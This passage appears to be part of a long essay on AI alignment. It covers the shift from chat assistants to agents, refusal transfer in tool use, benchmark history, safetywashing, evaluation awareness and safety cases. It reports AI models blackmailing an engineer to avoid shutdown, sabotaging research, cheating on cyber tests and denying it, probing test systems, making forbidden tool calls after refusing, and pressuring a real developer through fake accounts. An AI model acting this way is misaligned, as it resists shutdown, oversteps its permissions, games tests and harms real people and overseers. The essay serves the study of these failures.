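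The first reading is right about preference training. Developers could easily replace it wherever they had something better, so it does not meet the test for lock-in. The second reading describes the order of training correctly, but developers may have kept that order because it works well. If 164 examples at the end of training can outweigh 190 million tokens of earlier training text, a developer with a limited budget has good reason to focus on the end.

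To settle this, someone would have to compare a large model that learns from preferences throughout pretraining with one that has equally well-developed post-training, and nobody has. Until someone does, the early approach looks delayed rather than closed off. The delay may end soon, because OpenAI now counts the choice of pretraining data among the ways it aligned its most capable public model.

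## Why was alignment developed on a chat assistant, and what did that leave out?

A base model can continue any document, so post-training could have turned it into many kinds of tool, such as an editor, a search engine or a writer of stories in any voice. Developers mostly built chat assistants, and alignment researchers usually studied those.

### The case for a general assistant

In the 2021 Anthropic paper that compared preferences with imitation, Askell and colleagues also gave reasons for studying an assistant. They observed that most alignment research dealt with very specialised systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was speculative. They thought that anyone who can attack a problem directly needs a good excuse not to. Researchers used to have one, because no capable general-purpose AI existed to study, but large language models had removed it.

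They wanted an assistant that would accept any request in open conversation, for four reasons:

- People can ask such an assistant anything, so it can fail in very many ways, and researchers get to see where it falls short.
- A single general setting makes it easier to compare techniques and to save expensive ones, such as human feedback, for problems that cheaper ones can't solve.
- Existing language models already affected society, and a better-behaved assistant would reduce the harm.
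- Researchers worried about far more capable AI could first establish an aligned baseline with current models. If they kept failing, they would learn which problems were hardest and have a stronger argument for caution.

These are good reasons to study a general system, but they don't require one that only talks. An open conversation can cover any topic, though the assistant can only write. The format therefore gave a narrower view of possible failures than the first reason implied.

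Good behaviour for the assistant meant being helpful, honest and harmless. Askell and colleagues chose these words because they are "simple and memorable" and seemed to capture most of what they wanted. They also called the criteria subtle and ambiguous, and expected them to conflict. To be harmless, they wrote, an assistant should "politely refuse" to help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb, and ideally recognise disguised requests for such help.

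### Fourteen invented conversations

The first version of the character needed no training. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between people and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before the user's question. The base model then continued the text in the same manner. Askell and colleagues describe the writing as ad hoc. The two researchers wrote the conversations before the team had any tests for the assistant, and nobody tuned the text afterwards.

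The text, which jareddk published as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, introduces an AI that "tries to be helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". In the conversations, the assistant discusses whether to salt pasta water, writes a Python function and helps someone think through their feelings about a friend's parenting. When a user asks about an election in Bangladesh, the assistant, which cannot look anything up itself, suggests Google or Wikipedia because its memory is a bit hazy.

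None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, which the team attributed to the personality that the prompt conveyed. The prompt also reduced offensive text, and when the input was offensive, the reduction was greater for larger models. The prompt made small models worse at programming but the two largest slightly better.

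Askell and colleagues saw that this approach had limits. A model that imitates an honest-seeming character may make false claims about itself, for instance by implying that it can book a flight, which an assistant obviously couldn't do in 2021.

Other people had the same idea independently. A player of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-2, recalls setting up conversations with a friendly and very helpful "advanced AI" in the summer of 2020, and says such scenarios were among the most popular. Dialogue was evidently a fairly obvious way to get useful answers out of a base model.

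*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, TwinMind's machine-written summary of John Schulman's interview with Patel (2024), reports that OpenAI came to dialogue after its instruction-following models. It adds that Schulman worked on WebGPT, a question-answering project, before ChatGPT, and that Google was developing the chatbots Meena and LaMDA at about the same time, mostly for fun rather than for practical tasks. So at least three companies were working on dialogue before ChatGPT made it popular, and the format probably did not depend on the Anthropic paper.

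### What the format fixes

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how a dialogue turns a text predictor into an assistant. A base model is somewhat like an author who can write many characters. Developers give it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next lines.

The moon-landing request, which GPT-3 continued with more exercises, shows why this helps. In a transcript, the request comes after a label for the user's turn and before a label for the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation is an answer. In the 2021 version, the model ended its answer by producing the label for the user's next turn, and the software stopped there.

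The format settles several questions that look different once a model works as an agent. Take an agent that manages a company's email:

| Question | Chat assistant | Email agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is acting? | One helpful character | The same character, perhaps under a name the company chose |
| When does it act? | Once after each message | Many times without a new message from anyone |
| Who tells it what to do? | The user | The company, though incoming emails may also contain instructions |
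| What harm can it do? | Write something harmful | Send, delete or leak something |
| What is the usual safe act? | Refuse in words | Leave an action undone, stop halfway, or ask a person |

Refusal works well in a conversation because the assistant can decline a request before any harm occurs. But an agent may discover the problem at the twelfth step of a task that looked harmless at the first, and refusing then doesn't undo the eleven steps it has already taken.

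Refusal is a crude safety measure even for chat. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes safety training that focuses on the assistant's output instead of on hard refusals. This gives an assistant more options than complying or refusing, but they are all still ways of answering a user.

Having a single character creates a further dependence. In course notes on preference training, Lambert quotes the writer Scott Alexander's description of a model that has learned to avoid bad characters: "Now it only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant." Other characters can still appear, though. Anthropic's research summary *assistant axis* describes models that are usually professional but sometimes adopt evil alter egos or amplify users' delusions. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products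 in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They suggest that the model was drawing on the humans in its training text.

### How templates and interfaces spread it

OpenAI's first programming interface for language models, released in June 2020, accepted any text and returned a continuation. In March 2023 the company added a chat interface, which takes a list of messages, each with a role. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, and the other messages belong to the user or the assistant. A template joins the messages into one text, with special markers between them, and the model writes the next assistant message.

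By July 2023, the chat interface carried 97% of GPT use through OpenAI's programming interfaces, according to the company's *GPT-4 API general availability*. OpenAI wrote that it had no plans to release new public models for the older interface. It explained that chat's structure often produced better results and could handle the vast majority of earlier uses. Separating the user's text from the developer's instructions also lowered the risk of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, and retiring older models would free up computing capacity.

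The 97% overstates how much developers preferred conversation itself. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired products, lists text-davinci-003 at $20 per million tokens and a GPT-3.5 chat model from June 2023 at $1.50 to $2. OpenAI also offered GPT-4, its best model, through the chat interface. Many developers would have switched for the price or the quality even if they had no use for conversation.

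By the summer of 2023, developers could also give a model tools through the same chat interface. They did this with function calling, in which the developer describes some functions and the model can respond with a structured request to run one of them. An agent built this way is a chat assistant that takes actions in some of its turns. It has the same character, turn structure and safety training as the chat assistant, whether or not that training included any actions.

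The chat interface has been fairly easy to move away from. Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, dropped it for a newer interface in February 2026. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (2026), a developer's blog post, reports that the change improved the agent's scores on a software test. In autumn 2026, OpenAI still offered GPT-6.1 Sol through both interfaces and was testing a separate one for agents.

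### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models from several developers in charge of tasks in fictional companies. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 was among those that misbehaved. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause at Anthropic. They considered three explanations:

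1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a side effect of training for other abilities.
3. The safety training had a gap, so in these situations the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text about how AIs behave.

They largely blame the third. Nearly all the harmlessness exercises for Claude 4 were chats with a user, without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. They think that in the tests Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories often go.

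In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name. This suggests that the safety training was partly tied to one named character. Stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, and further reinforcement learning on harmlessness did not bring the misconduct back, which counts against the first two explanations. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody retrained Claude 4 with tool use in its safety data from the start to see whether the problem would have appeared.

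The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal has an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI didn't take the unethical option, but this barely helped. They got much better results by generating the responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and removing those instructions before training. The AI in these responses also behaved well, but it more often discussed the ethics of what it was doing.

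In the third kind of training data, by contrast, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around oversight for a reasonable purpose, and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant takes no action and uses no tools.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
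| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chat advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The rates average three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The advice data did as well as near-copies that contained 28 times as much text. Most of the advice data's effect depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

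The model trained on advice also seemed to learn something more general. It had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of both models trained on near-copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies is risky because it can keep a problem from showing up in the test without removing it.

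Longer texts also helped. A large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the team expects more such text to lower it further.

In another experiment, the team added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system messages to its existing chat exercises. The user requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for them. Models trained on a mixture that included these exercises improved faster on the agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they report it. They added the tools and changed the system messages at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

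The default to chat had left a gap, because years of chat-based safety training hadn't taught Claude how to behave as an agent. But three million tokens of chat data then closed much of it, so the chat format alone probably doesn't explain the gap. It came partly from a lack of tools and variety in the earlier data, and perhaps above all from a lack of explanations of why one action is better than another.

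These results come from one company, mainly from tests of its small and mid-sized models in a few invented situations. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released from Opus 4.5 onwards, but it doesn't claim that they would stop a model from learning to cheat in training exercises that reward cheating.

### Do refusals carry over in other models?

Other researchers have mostly asked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it when acting as an agent. In an early study, Kumar and others tested a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time in chat, 74% when put directly to the agent, and 100% when the researchers combined several attacks. The survey also cites a study of programming agents, in which wrapping a model in an agent made attacks 1.6 times as successful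 on average.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for cases where a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. They gave six models invented jobs in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and collected 17,420 results. All six models did this at least sometimes. When the system message encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A system message that stressed safety made these cases much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

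In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was being manipulated and should not play along. It then requested four passwords and access keys anyway, relying on the tools' own access controls to prevent harm.

The scoring makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Cartagena and Teixeira judged only the final message, after all the tool calls. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that holds sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model that opened a record, saw what it was and then declined to share it would count as a failure. That is sometimes right, since opening a patient's record can itself be a breach, but this behavior is different from refusing and then doing what the user wanted.

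Claude had a better record mainly because it more often didn't act, which is the agent's equivalent of a refusal. With a neutral system message, it made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but in about three quarters of its runs it called no tools at all. Among runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time.

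Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided part of the scoring problem by running the chat and the tool version separately. They put matching requests to five models with public weights, then counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of these, unsafe tool call when tools were available |
| --- | --- | --- |
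| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R has the lowest figure because it rarely used tools. It called one for 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, unlike the chat versions, so some of the gap may come from the more specific wording.

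The team then looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity linked to refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker pattern was associated with unsafe tool calls. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The models seem to have learned when not to act, but little about how to use a tool safely.

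The clearest evidence that chat training does carry over to tool use comes from Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave models a web address with either a harmful task or a request to summarise the page, and recorded whether the model opened it. Three commercial models opened the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful tasks and 93% to 99% of the summaries, so a harmful purpose did make them less likely to act. The researchers also trained some open models to refuse the same harmful requests in plain text, without tools. Harmful tool calls fell in the three cases where the model kept using tools for harmless requests, though each result comes from a single training run.

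This is partial transfer at best, because opening a web page is a mild action and the open models wrote a refusal alongside a third of their harmful calls. Transfer also varies between developers. In *SafeArena* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful web tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B refused hardly any. Together, the studies support Anthropic's diagnosis better than they support either extreme. Safety training in chat gives an agent some protection, but how much depends on the model, the system message and what the training contained.

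### The alternatives

Some developers used base models directly instead of chat assistants, by writing the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the text they wanted. A blogger on Tumblr ran a bot this way for several years, moving it to better base models as they appeared. The bot began by imitating the blogger's own posts and ended up entertaining other users.

A base model's output reflects what it learned before anyone shaped its character, and it can write in many voices. Base models are also harder to use, and InstructGPT's raters mostly preferred a model that followed instructions. Because a base model does not reliably decline dangerous requests, offering one to the public raises a safety problem.

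OpenAI also sold narrower tools without a character. Its list of retirements shows when they went:

| Product | Retirement announced | Shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, classification and question-answering services | June 2022 | December 2022 |
| Editing service | July 2023 | January 2024 |
| Original GPT-3 base models | July 2023 | January 2024 |
| Replacement base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002 | September 2025 | Scheduled for September 2026 |

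The editing service was the closest thing to a document-based interface. A developer sent a text and an instruction, and got the edited text back. OpenAI retired it because the chat models could do the same job. The retirements in the first row are harder to attribute to chat, since OpenAI announced them five months before ChatGPT came out, when general models were already replacing narrow services.

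A narrow tool is easier to test than an assistant that accepts any request, and it gives the user less reason to imagine a person behind the text. But it can still be misused. An editing service, for example, needs a policy for requests to edit a ransom note. If safety researchers had built on such tools, they would have had simpler systems to study, but their results might have carried over to general agents even less well than results from chat assistants.

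### What was lost, and what users would have wanted anyway

Outside researchers lost access to base models from the company that had done most to popularise them. They can still study models with public weights, and recent experiments with training documents depend on them, but they can't easily check what the most capable commercial models were like before post-training. Much of what the field has learned about AI behaviour is about one character, the chat assistant. Some critics accept the idea of a character but object to building it from three adjectives (helpful, honest and harmless). They would rather developers train a rounded personality and let helpfulness follow from it.

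The larger loss was time that could have been spent on aligning models' actions. Developers could give chat models tools by 2023, yet two years later Anthropic's harmlessness exercises included almost no tools. The browser-agent study, published in the meantime, had warned that an agent would do things its underlying model refused to discuss.

Demand explains why companies sold chat assistants. Game players, Google's engineers and OpenAI's customers were all moving towards dialogue or plain instructions before ChatGPT, and safety researchers with different preferences would have faced the same products by about 2023. But demand doesn't explain why the safety exercises stayed in chat format after the products had changed. Lock-in doesn't explain it either, because the fixes required only a small set of advice conversations and tool descriptions added to exercises Anthropic already had. Anthropic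 could have found the gap earlier by testing agents earlier. The best way to fill it was less obvious, and the success of plain chat advice surprised even the people who tried it.

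## Have benchmarks narrowed what counts as progress in safety?

Only tests that gave models tools revealed the gap in Claude 4's safety training. Researchers mostly find the failures they test for, and AI researchers have long tested mainly with benchmarks. Their practice of ranking systems by score predates AI safety and began as a way to win back funding.

### A competition in speech recognition

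From the early 1960s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave leading AI groups large grants with few conditions. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remember this as "patient money". The groups showed their systems in small demonstrations, which the audience judged by eye. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) quote an official history in which the managers looked for clues in a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

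By the mid-1980s, AI had fallen short of its promises and the money was drying up. Speech recognition had an especially bad name. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would show the agency what it was getting for its money. Researchers know the design as the common task framework:

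1. The funder chooses a task, such as transcribing speech, and gives every team the same practice recordings with correct transcripts.
2. Each team builds a system using these recordings.
3. The organisers run all the systems on a hidden test set, which consists of recordings that no team has seen.
4. One metric, here the share of words a system gets right, determines the ranking.
5. The winner receives the grant, and every team has to share its methods.

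The third step guards against memorising. A program that stored each practice recording with its transcript would get all of them right but fail on new sentences.

Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first competition in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's narrowly won. A year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won easily.

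The contest gave DARPA a result it could understand without trusting the person presenting it. It also settled an argument that years of debate had not. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

Other parts of AI copied the format but often dropped the secrecy. Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, machine learning researchers put them on the internet, where anyone could use them repeatedly.

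### Did benchmarks narrow machine learning?

Koch and Peterson argue that this success also made research less varied. Scientists usually judge a new idea on several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and whether it explains anything. A benchmark typically measures only accuracy. If researchers need a top score to publish, their safest choice is to make small improvements to the leading method. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning a research community that is productive but lacks variety, like a farm with a single crop.

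One sign of the change is that tables listing only final accuracy have largely replaced the learning curves often included in early machine learning papers. A learning curve shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method that learned quickly from little data looked good on it.

Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on its main rivals stayed level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

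These counts show that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarks caused the narrowing. By Koch and Peterson's own account, several families of methods had competed on benchmarks for about 25 years before one became dominant. Around 2012, graphics chips and very large datasets became available. Neural networks could exploit both far better than their rivals, another example of Hooker's hardware lottery. Researchers would have had good reason to switch under almost any system that rewarded results. Benchmarks probably made the switch faster and more complete.

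Deep learning is also the best argument for benchmarks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that most machine learning researchers had regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. In 2012, a deep network named AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs, with an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was nearly identical to one from 1989, but the network was much larger and was trained on graphics chips. A reviewer who valued novelty or elegance could have found reasons to reject it, but nobody could easily dismiss its score. Benchmark scores had also won acceptance for the hidden Markov model, despite the linguists' contempt for it.

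Benchmarks can help an unpopular method and still narrow a field, because they allow any method but fix the goal. This did little harm in speech recognition, where everyone agreed that the goal was to transcribe words correctly. Safety researchers disagree about what to measure, so fixing the goal too early could do much more harm.

Even when researchers agree on the goal, the choice of tasks can decide which model wins. Suppose one model scores 90 on reading and 60 on logic, while another scores 80 and 76. The second wins on average, 78 to 75, but the first wins if the organisers leave out logic. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Six models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different rankings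 of the top three or the top five.

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that a method has to win a benchmark lottery before the field sees it as good. More researchers then work on it and tune it, which improves its results further. This is the kind of self-reinforcement Arthur described, although the experiment shows only the first step. Many of the 55 models differed only in details of their design, so small differences in score could easily change their ranking.

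Rankings can be more stable when the tasks all come from one benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested how well a small selection of tasks reproduces the ranking of agents on the full set. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty kept the correlation between the two rankings above 0.87 (1 means the same order), even in the worst case, on all the benchmarks with enough such tasks. The correlation fell to 0.56 on a benchmark with only a handful of them. Evaluators can therefore often save money by running fewer tasks, but this doesn't help them decide which kinds of task belong in the test.

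### How much of a safety score is general ability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Center for AI Safety, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary ability tests don't. If a larger model automatically gets a better safety score, a company can present a more powerful product as a safer one, which is the practice the study is named after.

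To measure general ability with a single number, the researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. A model's capabilities score is its value on this sum. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

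One number can summarise a model's results on 12 tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between two of the tests was about 0.675. If every pair had that correlation, the first principal component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%, of the variation, which is close to the observed 71%.

The next step was to compare the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark. The team used Spearman's rank correlation:

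ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of the models have ranks that differ by one, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. They count correlations below 40% as low.

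The table gives their results for chat models. The team reversed some scales so that a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 79%; 62% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82% |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI (harm and power-seeking in text games); a test of telling users what they want to hear | −50%; −67% |
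| Avoiding common falsehoods | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA; QuALITY | 78%; 89% |
| Bias | Three tests | −37% to 33% |
| Older adversarial text tests | Three tests | 46% to 82% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) | Three attack methods | −43% to −28% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests | −88% to −81% |

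Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. Their labels could also be misleading. In the two moral areas, more capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to flatter users, and a developer could have reported only the first result.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95% sure and right 95% of the time. But a common measure, the Brier score, adds to the calibration error a term that depends on accuracy. This term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears much better calibrated. On the same set of questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with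 accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

A low correlation with general ability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Safety scores assigned by rolling dice would also have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations need careful interpretation too. Scores on the weapons tests correlate with general ability about as strongly as TruthfulQA scores do, but negatively, so nobody can improve them just by building a larger model.

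A high correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark useless. The correlation describes differences between models, whereas a developer may want to know what a training method does to one model. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, so InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA can't simply reflect a larger base model. Ren and colleagues accept this use in principle but doubt that people will use benchmarks only this way. A bias test called BBQ included one set of questions only for comparison, and scores on that set had a 77% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety result.

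Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that making models larger won't solve on its own. This is sensible if the trend continues, but the correlations come from models available by 2024, and new training methods can change them. For this reason, they also recommend checking the correlations regularly.

The survey of benchmarks also had to leave out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency and trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), much as DeepMind's gridworlds had left out interpretability. A field that judges progress by benchmarks can easily neglect such work, and a survey of benchmarks can't show how much the field has lost as a result.

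### What fixed tests reward and miss in 2026

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of tasks with the standard setup and all of them with a setup adapted to it. The standard setup is fairer for comparing products, but an evaluator who uses only that setup to test whether a model can do something dangerous may badly underestimate the model's abilities.

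Models can also get a high score by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A configuration error made one task impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

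Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. The gridworlds' designers let the program see whether a supervisor was present, but current models infer that they may be under test without being told. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

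Anthropic used a stricter measure, which checks whether a model's awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice, rather than whether the model only considered that it might be in a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and an AI judge then looked for signs of this influence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

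Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate how often it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11% of interactions).

How much this distorts a test depends on what the model does with the knowledge. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, and that it always behaves well when it recognises a test:

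| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the test shows |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 96% | 0.4% |

If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, all three rows should show 10%. To interpret a low rate, an evaluator therefore needs to know both how common awareness is and how it affects behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of that effect for Mythos 5.2, not even its direction.

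The direction is uncertain because a model may also behave worse if it believes nothing is real. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A capture-the-flag score does not reflect such harm because it measures only whether the model retrieved the data.

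Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation at AISI in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation.

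Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer models did better in the same kind of test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Training could have improved, or the newer models could have recognised the evaluation, and a single score can't distinguish between these explanations.

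### What developers have added to scores

Developers now also look for bad behaviour outside planned tests. OpenAI runs static tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misconduct, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Anthropic's search for past break-ins shows what this kind of evidence can add. After finding that Claude had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

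Such a search covers situations that nobody designed to test honesty or restraint, but it can still miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents. The company found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, so the prospect of outside review helped expose the gap. The searches also depend on AI reviewers and on readable records of what a model did and why. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

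Outside reviewers can check a developer's interpretation only as far as the developer lets them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one of Anthropic's central safety arguments. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

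Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with evaluation awareness. They could then look for signs of awareness that the model doesn't express in words, and alter its internal activity during a test to see whether its behaviour changes. This would measure the effect of awareness on behaviour, which the awareness figures don't measure.

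A safety case brings such evidence together. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in which each claim has its own support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this form in its discussion of misalignment. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support the claim:

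- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training processes behind the current models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment of the current models makes it unlikely.

The argument's conclusion is stronger than any one of its parts would support, which is reasonable if the parts can fail independently. If each part would miss a real problem 20% of the time and the misses are independent, all four would miss it together only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. If one weakness affects all of them, the figure could be as high as 20%. Evaluation awareness could be such a weakness, since researchers learned about the earlier models partly through tests too. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that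 this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Much of the evidence in a safety case still comes from tests. Even monitors meant to catch misbehaviour in use need an evaluation to show how much they catch. Safety cases replace the ranking of models by score, not the tests themselves. Unlike a benchmark score, which can only go up or down, a safety case can include an incident, a gap in the evidence or a finding about a model's internals, so it is a better way to decide whether to release a particular model.

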